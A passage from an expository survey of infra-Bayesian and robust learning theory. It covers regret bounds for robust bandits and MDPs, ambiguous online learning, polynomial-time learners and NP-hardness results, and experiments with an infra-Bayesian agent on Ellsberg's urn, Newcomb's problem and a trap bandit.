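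$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\overline M)=\min_{\lambda>0}\Big(\max\big(\mathrm{dec}_\lambda(\mathcal H,\overline M),\,0\big)+\lambda\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

It limits the regret of a round in which the estimate is within about $\varepsilon$ of the true law. Write $\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ for its value at the worst estimate. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared distances from the estimates to the true law add up to at most $\beta$, and the estimates overstate the total reward by at most $\alpha$. Appel and Kosoy's version of Estimation-to-Decisions then has regret of at most

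$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

A small $\beta$ makes $\alpha$ small in the classical theory, but not here. Suppose the true law guarantees that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the estimate is 0.9. The estimate agrees perfectly with the law but overstates the reward by 0.1 in every round.

### Estimating with a prediction market

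Averaging past outcomes does not solve this problem, because the average can keep overstating the reward while Murphy changes behaviour. Appel and Kosoy instead compute each forecast as the odds in an imaginary prediction market, an idea they take partly from work on logical induction. Every law in a finite class has a bettor that bets against any forecast the law forbids. A pessimist bets that the reward will be lower than the forecast. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

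Suppose the forecast probability of heads is 0.5, but under one law the true probability is at least 0.8. That law's bettor multiplies its wealth by about 1.32 on heads and 0.68 on tails. It would break even on average if the forecast were right, but gains 19% a toss on average if heads has probability 0.8. With a million laws in the class, each bettor starts with about one two-millionth of the total wealth. If heads had probability 0.8 and the forecast stayed at 0.5, this bettor would typically have more than the total wealth after about a hundred tosses, which is impossible. The forecasts therefore can't contradict a true law for long. The pessimist keeps them from overstating the reward in the same way.

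For a finite class, this gives $\beta\le\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$. With a million laws and a 1% chance of failure, this bound is about 19, however long play lasts. The bound on $\alpha$ is of order $\sqrt T$.

For an infinite class, the method picks finitely many representative laws and enlarges each to include every distribution within a small distance of it. An enlarged law contains all the laws it represents, so it is true whenever one of them is. An ordinary hypothesis is a single distribution and can't be enlarged this way, so the classical proof handles infinite classes differently.

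### What the coefficient can decide

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm has regret of order at most $T^p$, for some $p<1$, under every law in the class. This *power-law learnability* is stronger than vanishing average regret, since a regret of $T/\log T$ vanishes on average but grows faster than $T^p$ for every $p<1$.

If estimation is possible with errors that grow more slowly than some power of $T$ with exponent below 1, the fuzzy coefficient determines whether a class is learnable in this sense. The upper bound shows that the class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can succeed if it shrinks more slowly than every positive power.

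The bounds do not settle the best rate, as the following cases show when the cost of estimation and logarithmic factors are left out.

| Size of the fuzzy coefficient | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | Theorem does not apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

The classical bounds are much closer together.

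For Kosoy's linear class, the fuzzy coefficient is at most of order $(1/\sigma+1)R\sqrt{WZ}\,\varepsilon$, up to a logarithm, and $\beta$ is of order $Z\log T$. Putting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$ into the upper bound gives regret of order

$$Z\left(\frac1\sigma+1\right)R\,\sqrt{WT}.$$

This bound is smaller than the 2024 bound by a factor of $Z$ and grows linearly with the number of parameters, as the best bounds for ordinary linear bandits do.

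*Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025), from the same conference, extends the coefficient to a framework that covers robust decision making and learning under privacy constraints.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In a *robust Markov decision process*, which Gelb calls a supra-MDP, Murphy picks the transition probabilities from a set at every step. In the episodic version, the learner chooses a policy at the start of each episode, so policies correspond to the arms of a bandit.

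With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. They assume roughly that Murphy can always hold the expected total reward of an episode to at most 1. The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues in 2021, was $H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where one factor of $H$ comes from scaling rewards differently. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 50 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions.

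The proof replaces each law with a much simpler one. In Gelb's tiger example, the simplified law keeps only the fact that managing the population in the first year is worth at least 1.84 over the two years. It leaves out the other action and the separate transition probabilities. The simplified law is true whenever the full law is, and it guarantees the same value, so a learner with low regret under all such simplified laws also has low regret under the full laws.

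Most research on robust decision processes aims instead to train an agent in a simulator and deploy it in a world that differs somewhat from the simulator. The set of transition distributions is usually a ball around the simulator's own distribution, and the agent's data come from the centre of the ball. This requires a simulator whose errors stay within the ball. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the sets can have any convex shape, and the agent learns from the world in which Murphy is already acting. They cite one earlier study in which the agent also learned this way, but each transition there was either an ordinary distribution or a set that the agent knew in advance.

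The two lines of research also define regret differently. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026), which has several agents learning at once, sums the differences between the worst-case values of the agents' policies and those of their best responses. An agent with a fragile policy therefore has regret even if nothing goes wrong. Appel and Kosoy count the reward the learner actually receives, so a fragile policy adds regret only when Murphy exploits it.

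The bounds are therefore not directly comparable. For a single agent whose transitions are linear in $d$ features, *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reports that the best known upper bound on regret over $K$ episodes is of order $dH\min(1/\rho,H)\sqrt K$, where $\rho$ is the size of the ball. This bound assumes that the data cover all the relevant situations, and it is larger than the known lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$. The upper bound is lower for a larger ball. If Murphy can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at every step, an advantage lasts only about $1/\rho$ steps, so good and bad states differ less in value. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends such results beyond linear features.

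### Predicting what is possible

A learner with low robust regret earns what the true law guarantees, but may never learn what that law is. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that must state what the law allows, in a setting without rewards or probabilities. A hypothesis $h$ assigns to each instance $x$ a set $h(x)$ of possible labels, drawn from a finite set. For example, $x$ could be the text of a program so far, and $h(x)$ the set of characters that can legally come next. If a Python program begins with "2=", the next character must be another "=", whereas many characters can follow "2==".

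In each round the learner sees an instance $x$, predicts a set of labels $\alpha$, and then sees a label $y$ that the true hypothesis $h^*$ allows. The prediction is correct if

$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

The learner makes an *overconfidence* mistake when it leaves out the label that appears, and an *underconfidence* mistake when it includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. It may not notice an underconfidence mistake. The learner doesn't have to find the whole set $h^*(x)$, because some labels in the set might never appear.

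In classical online learning, where each instance has one correct label, the number of mistakes the best learner can be forced to make either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to the number of rounds $N$. Kosoy proved that in ambiguous online learning this number has exactly three possible growth rates: constant, $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors, and $N$.

A simple class shows where $\sqrt N$ comes from. The instances are whole numbers and the labels are 0 and 1. One unknown number $k$ always has the label 1, while every other number can have either label. Predicting $\{0,1\}$ is a mistake at $k$, but the learner can't detect this because it sees the label 1 either way. Suppose the learner predicts $\{0,1\}$ for a number until it has seen that number 100 times, always with the label 1, and then switches to $\{1\}$.

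- At $k$, the learner makes 100 underconfidence mistakes and then no more.
- At any other number, it makes at most one overconfidence mistake, because a single 0 proves that the number is not $k$. Each of these mistakes takes at least 101 rounds.

Over 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most 100 + 99 = 199 mistakes. By Kosoy's lower bound, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least 100. Randomising can reduce the expected number of mistakes by at most a factor that doesn't depend on $N$.

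Two quantities determine which case applies. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force in classical online learning. Here, each set $h(x)$ counts as a single label. If this dimension is infinite, an adversary can force a mistake in every round.

The *ambiguous Littlestone dimension* is defined using trees of possible games. Each node is an instance, its branches are labels that might appear, and each leaf is a hypothesis that allows all the labels on the path to it. If the learner's prediction leaves out one of the labels at a node, the adversary shows that label. If the prediction includes them all, the adversary follows a branch marked in advance, and the learner has made a mistake if the hypothesis at the leaf forbids any of the node's labels. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes that some tree forces on every path. If it is finite, it equals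 the constant in the first case. If it is infinite but the ordinary dimension is finite, the number of mistakes grows like $\sqrt N$.

The same three cases were already known from *apple tasting*, in which a learner has to taste an apple to find out whether it is good. Kosoy showed that every apple-tasting problem translates into an ambiguous one with the same number of mistakes. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies similar hypotheses but an easier task, in which the learner has to name only one acceptable label.

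All of Kosoy's results here assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Removing that assumption is an open problem, and early attempts suggested that the classical methods do not work without it. Another open problem is to let each hypothesis predict a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions, over labels, as in robust bandits.

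## Which learners can be computed, and the first working agents, 2026

A regret bound limits how much reward a learner loses, but not how long it computes between pulls. Kosoy's IUCB has to search a continuum of laws for the one with the highest guarantee, and the prediction market of 2025 needs a bettor for every representative law. Appel and Kosoy did not address how much computation these methods take. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak described a class of robust bandits that a learner can handle in *polynomial time*, meaning its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds.

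### An ellipsoid that grows

In this class, an arm $x$ and an outcome $y$ are each a point in a ball, and the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=a\cdot x+b\cdot y$. The law is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. If we combine the arm and outcome into one vector $w=(1,x,y)$ with $q$ entries, the equations confine the average $w$ to an unknown subspace.

The learner doesn't estimate the equations. It records which vectors $w$ Murphy has shown to be possible, using an ellipsoid

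$$E_V=\{w:\ w^TV^{-1}w\le 1\},$$

where $V$ is a $q\times q$ matrix. Unlike the ellipsoid for an ordinary linear bandit, which shrinks as data come in, this one starts small and grows. The learner is optimistic because it assumes that Murphy can produce only what the ellipsoid already contains.

The simpler of the two learners works in blocks of $n$ pulls:

1. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome at all for some arm, the learner picks such an arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid.
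2. It pulls that arm $n$ times and averages the outcomes to get a vector $\bar w$.
3. If $\bar w$ lies outside the ellipsoid, it adds $\bar w\bar w^T$ to $V$, which stretches the ellipsoid just far enough to take in $\bar w$.

Suppose each arm is a number $x$ from −1 to 1, the outcome is a point in the disc of radius 1, and the reward is $y_1+y_2/2$. The law fixes the average of $y_1$ at $0.6x$ and sets no condition on $y_2$. With $n=10{,}000$, the ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 0.01. If we ignore noise and Murphy at first keeps $y_2$ at 0, play might begin as follows.

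| Block | Arm | Average outcome | Reward per pull | What the ellipsoid contains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | Outcomes only for arms very close to 1 |
| 2 | −1 | (−0.6, 0) | −0.6 | For every arm, outcomes near $(0.6x,0)$ |
| 3 | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.2 | For arm 1, values of $y_2$ down to −0.8 |

After the second block the learner expects 0.6 from arm 1, and after the third it corrects this to 0.2, the true guarantee. All other arms now look worse, so the learner stays with arm 1.

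Each update at least doubles the determinant of $V$. The vectors $w$ have bounded length, so this can happen only about $\log n$ times. A block that causes an update may lose an amount of order $n$. In any other block the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, so the learner earns at least what it expected. The ellipsoid stays within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the true subspace, and transversality turns this into a shortfall of at most order $1/\sqrt n$ per pull. The total regret is therefore about

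$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

and blocks of $T^{2/3}$ pulls give regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### A penalty and a stopping rule

In the third block above, the learner pulled arm 1 ten thousand times, although the first few outcomes were already far outside the ellipsoid. The second learner avoids this waste. It scores each arm by

$$U(x)=\min_{y}\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\big],\qquad p(x,y)=w^TV^{-1}w,\qquad \lambda=\sqrt T .$$

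Murphy may now pick any outcome in the ball, but an outcome unlike those seen so far raises the score. The learner pulls the arm with the highest score and recalculates the average outcome $\bar y$ after every pull. It ends the block once $n\,p(x,\bar y)\ge 1$, where $n$ is now the number of pulls so far in the block. It then adds $n\,\bar w\bar w^T$ to $V$. If $V$ starts as the identity matrix and Murphy has never moved $y_2$ before, a switch to $y_2=-0.8$ has a penalty $p$ of at least 0.64, so the block ends within two pulls.

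The regret bound follows in three steps:

1. For the best arm, an outcome with penalty $p$ pays at least $V^*-c\sqrt p$, where $V^*$ is the reward that the true law guarantees and $c$ depends on the dimensions, on transversality and on $\log T$. Since $\lambda p-c\sqrt p$ is never below $-c^2/(4\lambda)$, the best arm's score is at least $V^*-c^2/(4\lambda)$.
2. The arm that the learner pulls has a score at least as high. Its average reward therefore falls short of $V^*$ by at most $\lambda p+c^2/(4\lambda)$.
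3. Over a block of $n$ pulls the loss is at most $\lambda np+nc^2/(4\lambda)$. The stopping rule keeps $np$ below 4, so the first term is at most $4\lambda$, however long the block lasts.

With $J$ blocks, the regret is at most $4\lambda J+c^2T/(4\lambda)$. Since $J$ grows only logarithmically, setting $\lambda=\sqrt T$ gives regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. The learner also chooses arms rarely, at most about 360 times in a million rounds when arms and outcomes are ten-dimensional.

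The constants are large. In the disc example, the proven bound falls below the trivial one, which comes from the range of the rewards, only after about 300 billion rounds. The proven bound also grows with the square of $1+1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the transversality constant, while the 2025 bound grows linearly with $1+1/\sigma$. The growth is faster because the learner works without knowing $\sigma$ and so can't adjust $\lambda$ to it.

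Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly by themselves. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve it to $\sqrt T$.

### How duality makes the choice of arm computable

The first learner chooses the arm that maximises a minimum over outcomes. Trying arms one at a time is infeasible in many dimensions. *Lagrangian duality* replaces the minimum with a maximum, so a single search can cover both maximisations.

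Suppose Murphy wants the smallest number that lies both in $[-1,1]$ and in $[0.5,3]$. We let Murphy pick a number $s$ from the first interval and a number $u$ from the second, and charge a price $z$ for any difference between them. Murphy then minimises

$$s+z(s-u)=(1+z)s-zu .$$

The two choices no longer depend on each other. At $z=0$ Murphy picks $s=-1$, and the value is −1. The value is 0 at $z=-2$ and 0.5 at $z=-1$, and 0.5 is the true answer. No $z$ can give a value above the true answer, because Murphy can always choose $s=u$, which makes the penalty zero. Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax theorem ensures that the best $z$ reaches the true answer whenever the two sets are compact and convex, as they are here.

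In the bandit, the two sets are the vectors $w$ that are possible for the given arm and the ellipsoid $E_V$. Minimising a linear function over a ball or an ellipsoid has an explicit solution, so the arm's worst-case reward becomes

$$a\cdot x+\sup_z\Big[z_0+z_X\cdot x-\sqrt{z^TVz}-\|b+z_D\|\Big],$$

where $z=(z_0,z_X,z_D)$ has one part for each part of $w$. The learner can now maximise over $x$ and $z$ together.

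The first learner must also check whether there is an arm with no outcomes in the ellipsoid. If there is, the strict separation theorem gives a plane between the ellipsoid and that arm's set of outcomes, with a gap on both sides. Finding the arm and plane with the largest gap is again a single maximisation. The second learner skips this test because its score allows every outcome in the ball.

These maximisations are still not concave, since they contain the product $z_X\cdot x$. But they need only nine quadratic constraints for the first learner and six for the second, whatever the dimension. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 that such problems can be solved to any accuracy in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and one of them defines a bounded ellipsoid. Each extra digit of accuracy adds little computing time, so the learner can make the error too small to affect its regret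 rate.

### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak proved that several small changes to their class make it *NP-hard*. A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

| Change | Hard problem that a learner would solve |
| --- | --- |
| Outcomes lie in a simplex instead of a ball | Maximum cut |
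| Arms lie in a general polytope instead of a ball | Maximum cut |
| The equations multiply the outcome by the arm (trilinear constraints) | Clique |

*Maximum cut* asks for a division of a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. For the second row of the table, let an arm assign a number $x_i$ from −1 to 1 to each point, so that the arms form a cube. The law fixes one coordinate of the average outcome for each link between points $i$ and $j$, at $\gamma(x_i-x_j)$ for a small constant $\gamma$. The reward is one further coordinate, which Murphy makes as negative as the ball allows:

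$$-\sqrt{1-\gamma^2\sum_{\text{links}}(x_i-x_j)^2}\,.$$

The best arm maximises the sum, and some corner of the cube always does this. A corner puts every point at 1 or −1, so it divides the points into two groups, and the sum is four times the number of links between the groups. Finding the best arm therefore means finding the maximum cut. Standard linear algebra could easily maximise the same sum over a ball, but a cube for 100 points has $2^{100}$ corners.

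The simplex is one polytope that causes no difficulty. If the arms form a simplex of dimension $d$, only its $d+1$ corners matter, and Exp3 can treat them as separate arms.

The simplex is the more serious obstacle. A probability distribution over finitely many outcomes is a point of a simplex, so laws that put linear equations on these probabilities are hard in general when there are many outcomes.

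Trilinear constraints already belong to Kosoy's 2024 class. That class has a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$, but no efficient learner can handle the whole class unless the hard problems can be solved efficiently. The proof uses a construction in which each arm has exactly one possible average outcome. Murphy therefore has no choice to make, so the difficulty doesn't come from worst-case reasoning.

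All three results show that it is hard to *plan*, that is, to find a good arm when the law is already known. Learning is therefore hard too, because a planner could run an efficient learner against a simulated Murphy and return the arm from a random round. If the learner's average regret is low, that arm is probably close to the best.

The converse fails. Suppose there are $n$ people, and each group of $k$ of them has an arm and a law. Under the law for group $U$, all pairs within $U$ are friends and Murphy chooses whether each other pair is. An arm's reward is the share of pairs in its group who are friends. Planning is trivial, because the best arm under the law for $U$ is the arm for $U$. But Murphy can show the same complete list of friendships in every round. If the list contains a group of $k$ mutual friends, it is consistent with that group's law, which guarantees a reward of 1. A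 learner with low regret must therefore find such a group, which is the NP-hard *clique* problem. The learner has all the relevant data after one round, so only the computation is difficult.

### An agent that stores corners

By May 2026, Aryal and colleagues had built a working infra-Bayesian agent for much smaller problems, with finitely many outcomes and no state that changes between rounds.

An infradistribution contains infinitely many a-measures, but the program stores only the *extremal* ones, the corners of the set of minimal points. Murphy can always find a worst choice at a corner. The update before rescaling is linear, so it keeps straight lines straight and creates no new corners. The program can therefore update the stored a-measures one by one.

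For Ellsberg's urn there are two corners, one for an urn without black balls and one for an urn without yellow balls. If yellow would have paid 1 and the player is told that the ball is not yellow, the first corner becomes a weight of 1/3 on red plus a constant of 2/3, and the second becomes weights of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black with no constant. The lower of a bet's values at the two corners is 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, the same as under the full update.

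A list of corners can become very long. If each of 30 arms has its own interval of possible reward probabilities, the allowed combinations form a box with $2^{30}$ corners, about a billion. Kosoy and Pathak's ellipsoid needs just a matrix, but works only for laws of the right form.

In each round the agent compares a grid of policies, some of them randomized, and follows the one with the highest lower expectation. Aryal and colleagues first checked the code by giving the agent a single a-measure, which leaves Murphy no choice. On four two-armed bandits, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent using the same random numbers.

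### Known intervals and a known predictor

The next test is a bandit in which the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 a round. At worst, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and the agent expects 0.3 less a round than the first arm would give. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better can expect up to 0.5 less a round than the second arm would give.

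Each Bayesian in this comparison starts out certain of one corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also pull the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that it can use the intervals directly, while a Bayesian must also choose a prior, because the intervals do not determine one.

The agent never switches, even if the first arm gives higher rewards for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this as the safe response, since those rewards might be a lure. But Exp3 also needs no prior, and it does learn. Its regret bound guarantees an expected reward over a million rounds of at least 0.398 a round whatever the mechanism does, and nearly 0.7 a round if the first arm keeps giving 0.7.

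The agent's regret in this test grows linearly, which the paper lists as a limitation. The paper measures regret against the best policy for the true probabilities. Under the robust standard, which measures regret against the payoff the intervals guarantee, always pulling the second arm has no regret. The linear growth therefore doesn't contradict the robust regret bounds, but the experiment doesn't test those bounds either.

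In the test of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds 1 dollar. The other box holds 10 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to leave the visible one, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $10(1-\alpha)+1$. Taking one box is therefore better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and the agent switches to it at that point. The agent also finds the best policy in related games, some of which require it to randomise.

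The agent is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. It succeeds because it evaluates whole policies, using a model of how the predictor responds to each. Any program that maximised the same formula would make the same choices.

### The trap bandit

In the most informative experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which pays 1 with probability 0.3. If the world is risky, the better-paying arm also sometimes causes a catastrophe worth −1,000. The reported regrets imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe at each pull of the dangerous arm. Despite the experiment's name, this arm is not a trap in the sense of learning theory, because the agent can carry on after a catastrophe.

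The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward, but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents do assign one. Some of them are greedy, and others use posterior sampling.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Share of runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
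| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.645 | 624.0 | 960.0 |
| 0.99 | Posterior sampling | 0.99 | 0.080 | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 0.99 | Posterior sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 580.8 | 950.4 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | Posterior sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

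In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. The wrong prior is nearly as harmful as never learning. An agent that pulled the dangerous arm in all 100 rounds, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time, would meet a catastrophe with probability $1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$.

When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leaves it with a reward of about 30 in a typical run instead of 70. It works out which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids it, because that arm would be the dangerous one in a risky world. The percentiles don't show the greedy Bayesian's losses in the one run in a hundred where the world is risky. But even if it pulled the dangerous arm in every round of those runs, its average regret would rise by only about 10, a quarter of what the infra-Bayesian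 agent loses. An agent that knows which arm gives the higher reward should avoid it only if the chance of a risky world is above 4%.

These results depend heavily on how Aryal and colleagues set up the beliefs. They chose a prior of 0.01 for worlds that were risky 99% of the time and reported no intermediate values. They also combined "safe" and "risky" as a union, which has no weights that evidence could shift. Infra-Bayesian theory also allows a mixture with a prior over the two, and an agent using one would have acted like the Bayesians.

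The Bayesians' hypotheses also included the true world in every run, so the problem was realizable. The experiment shows what happens when a prior is badly wrong. Testing the nonrealizable case would require an environment that is outside the Bayesians' class but still satisfies some law, such as the stream in which every other bit is 0.
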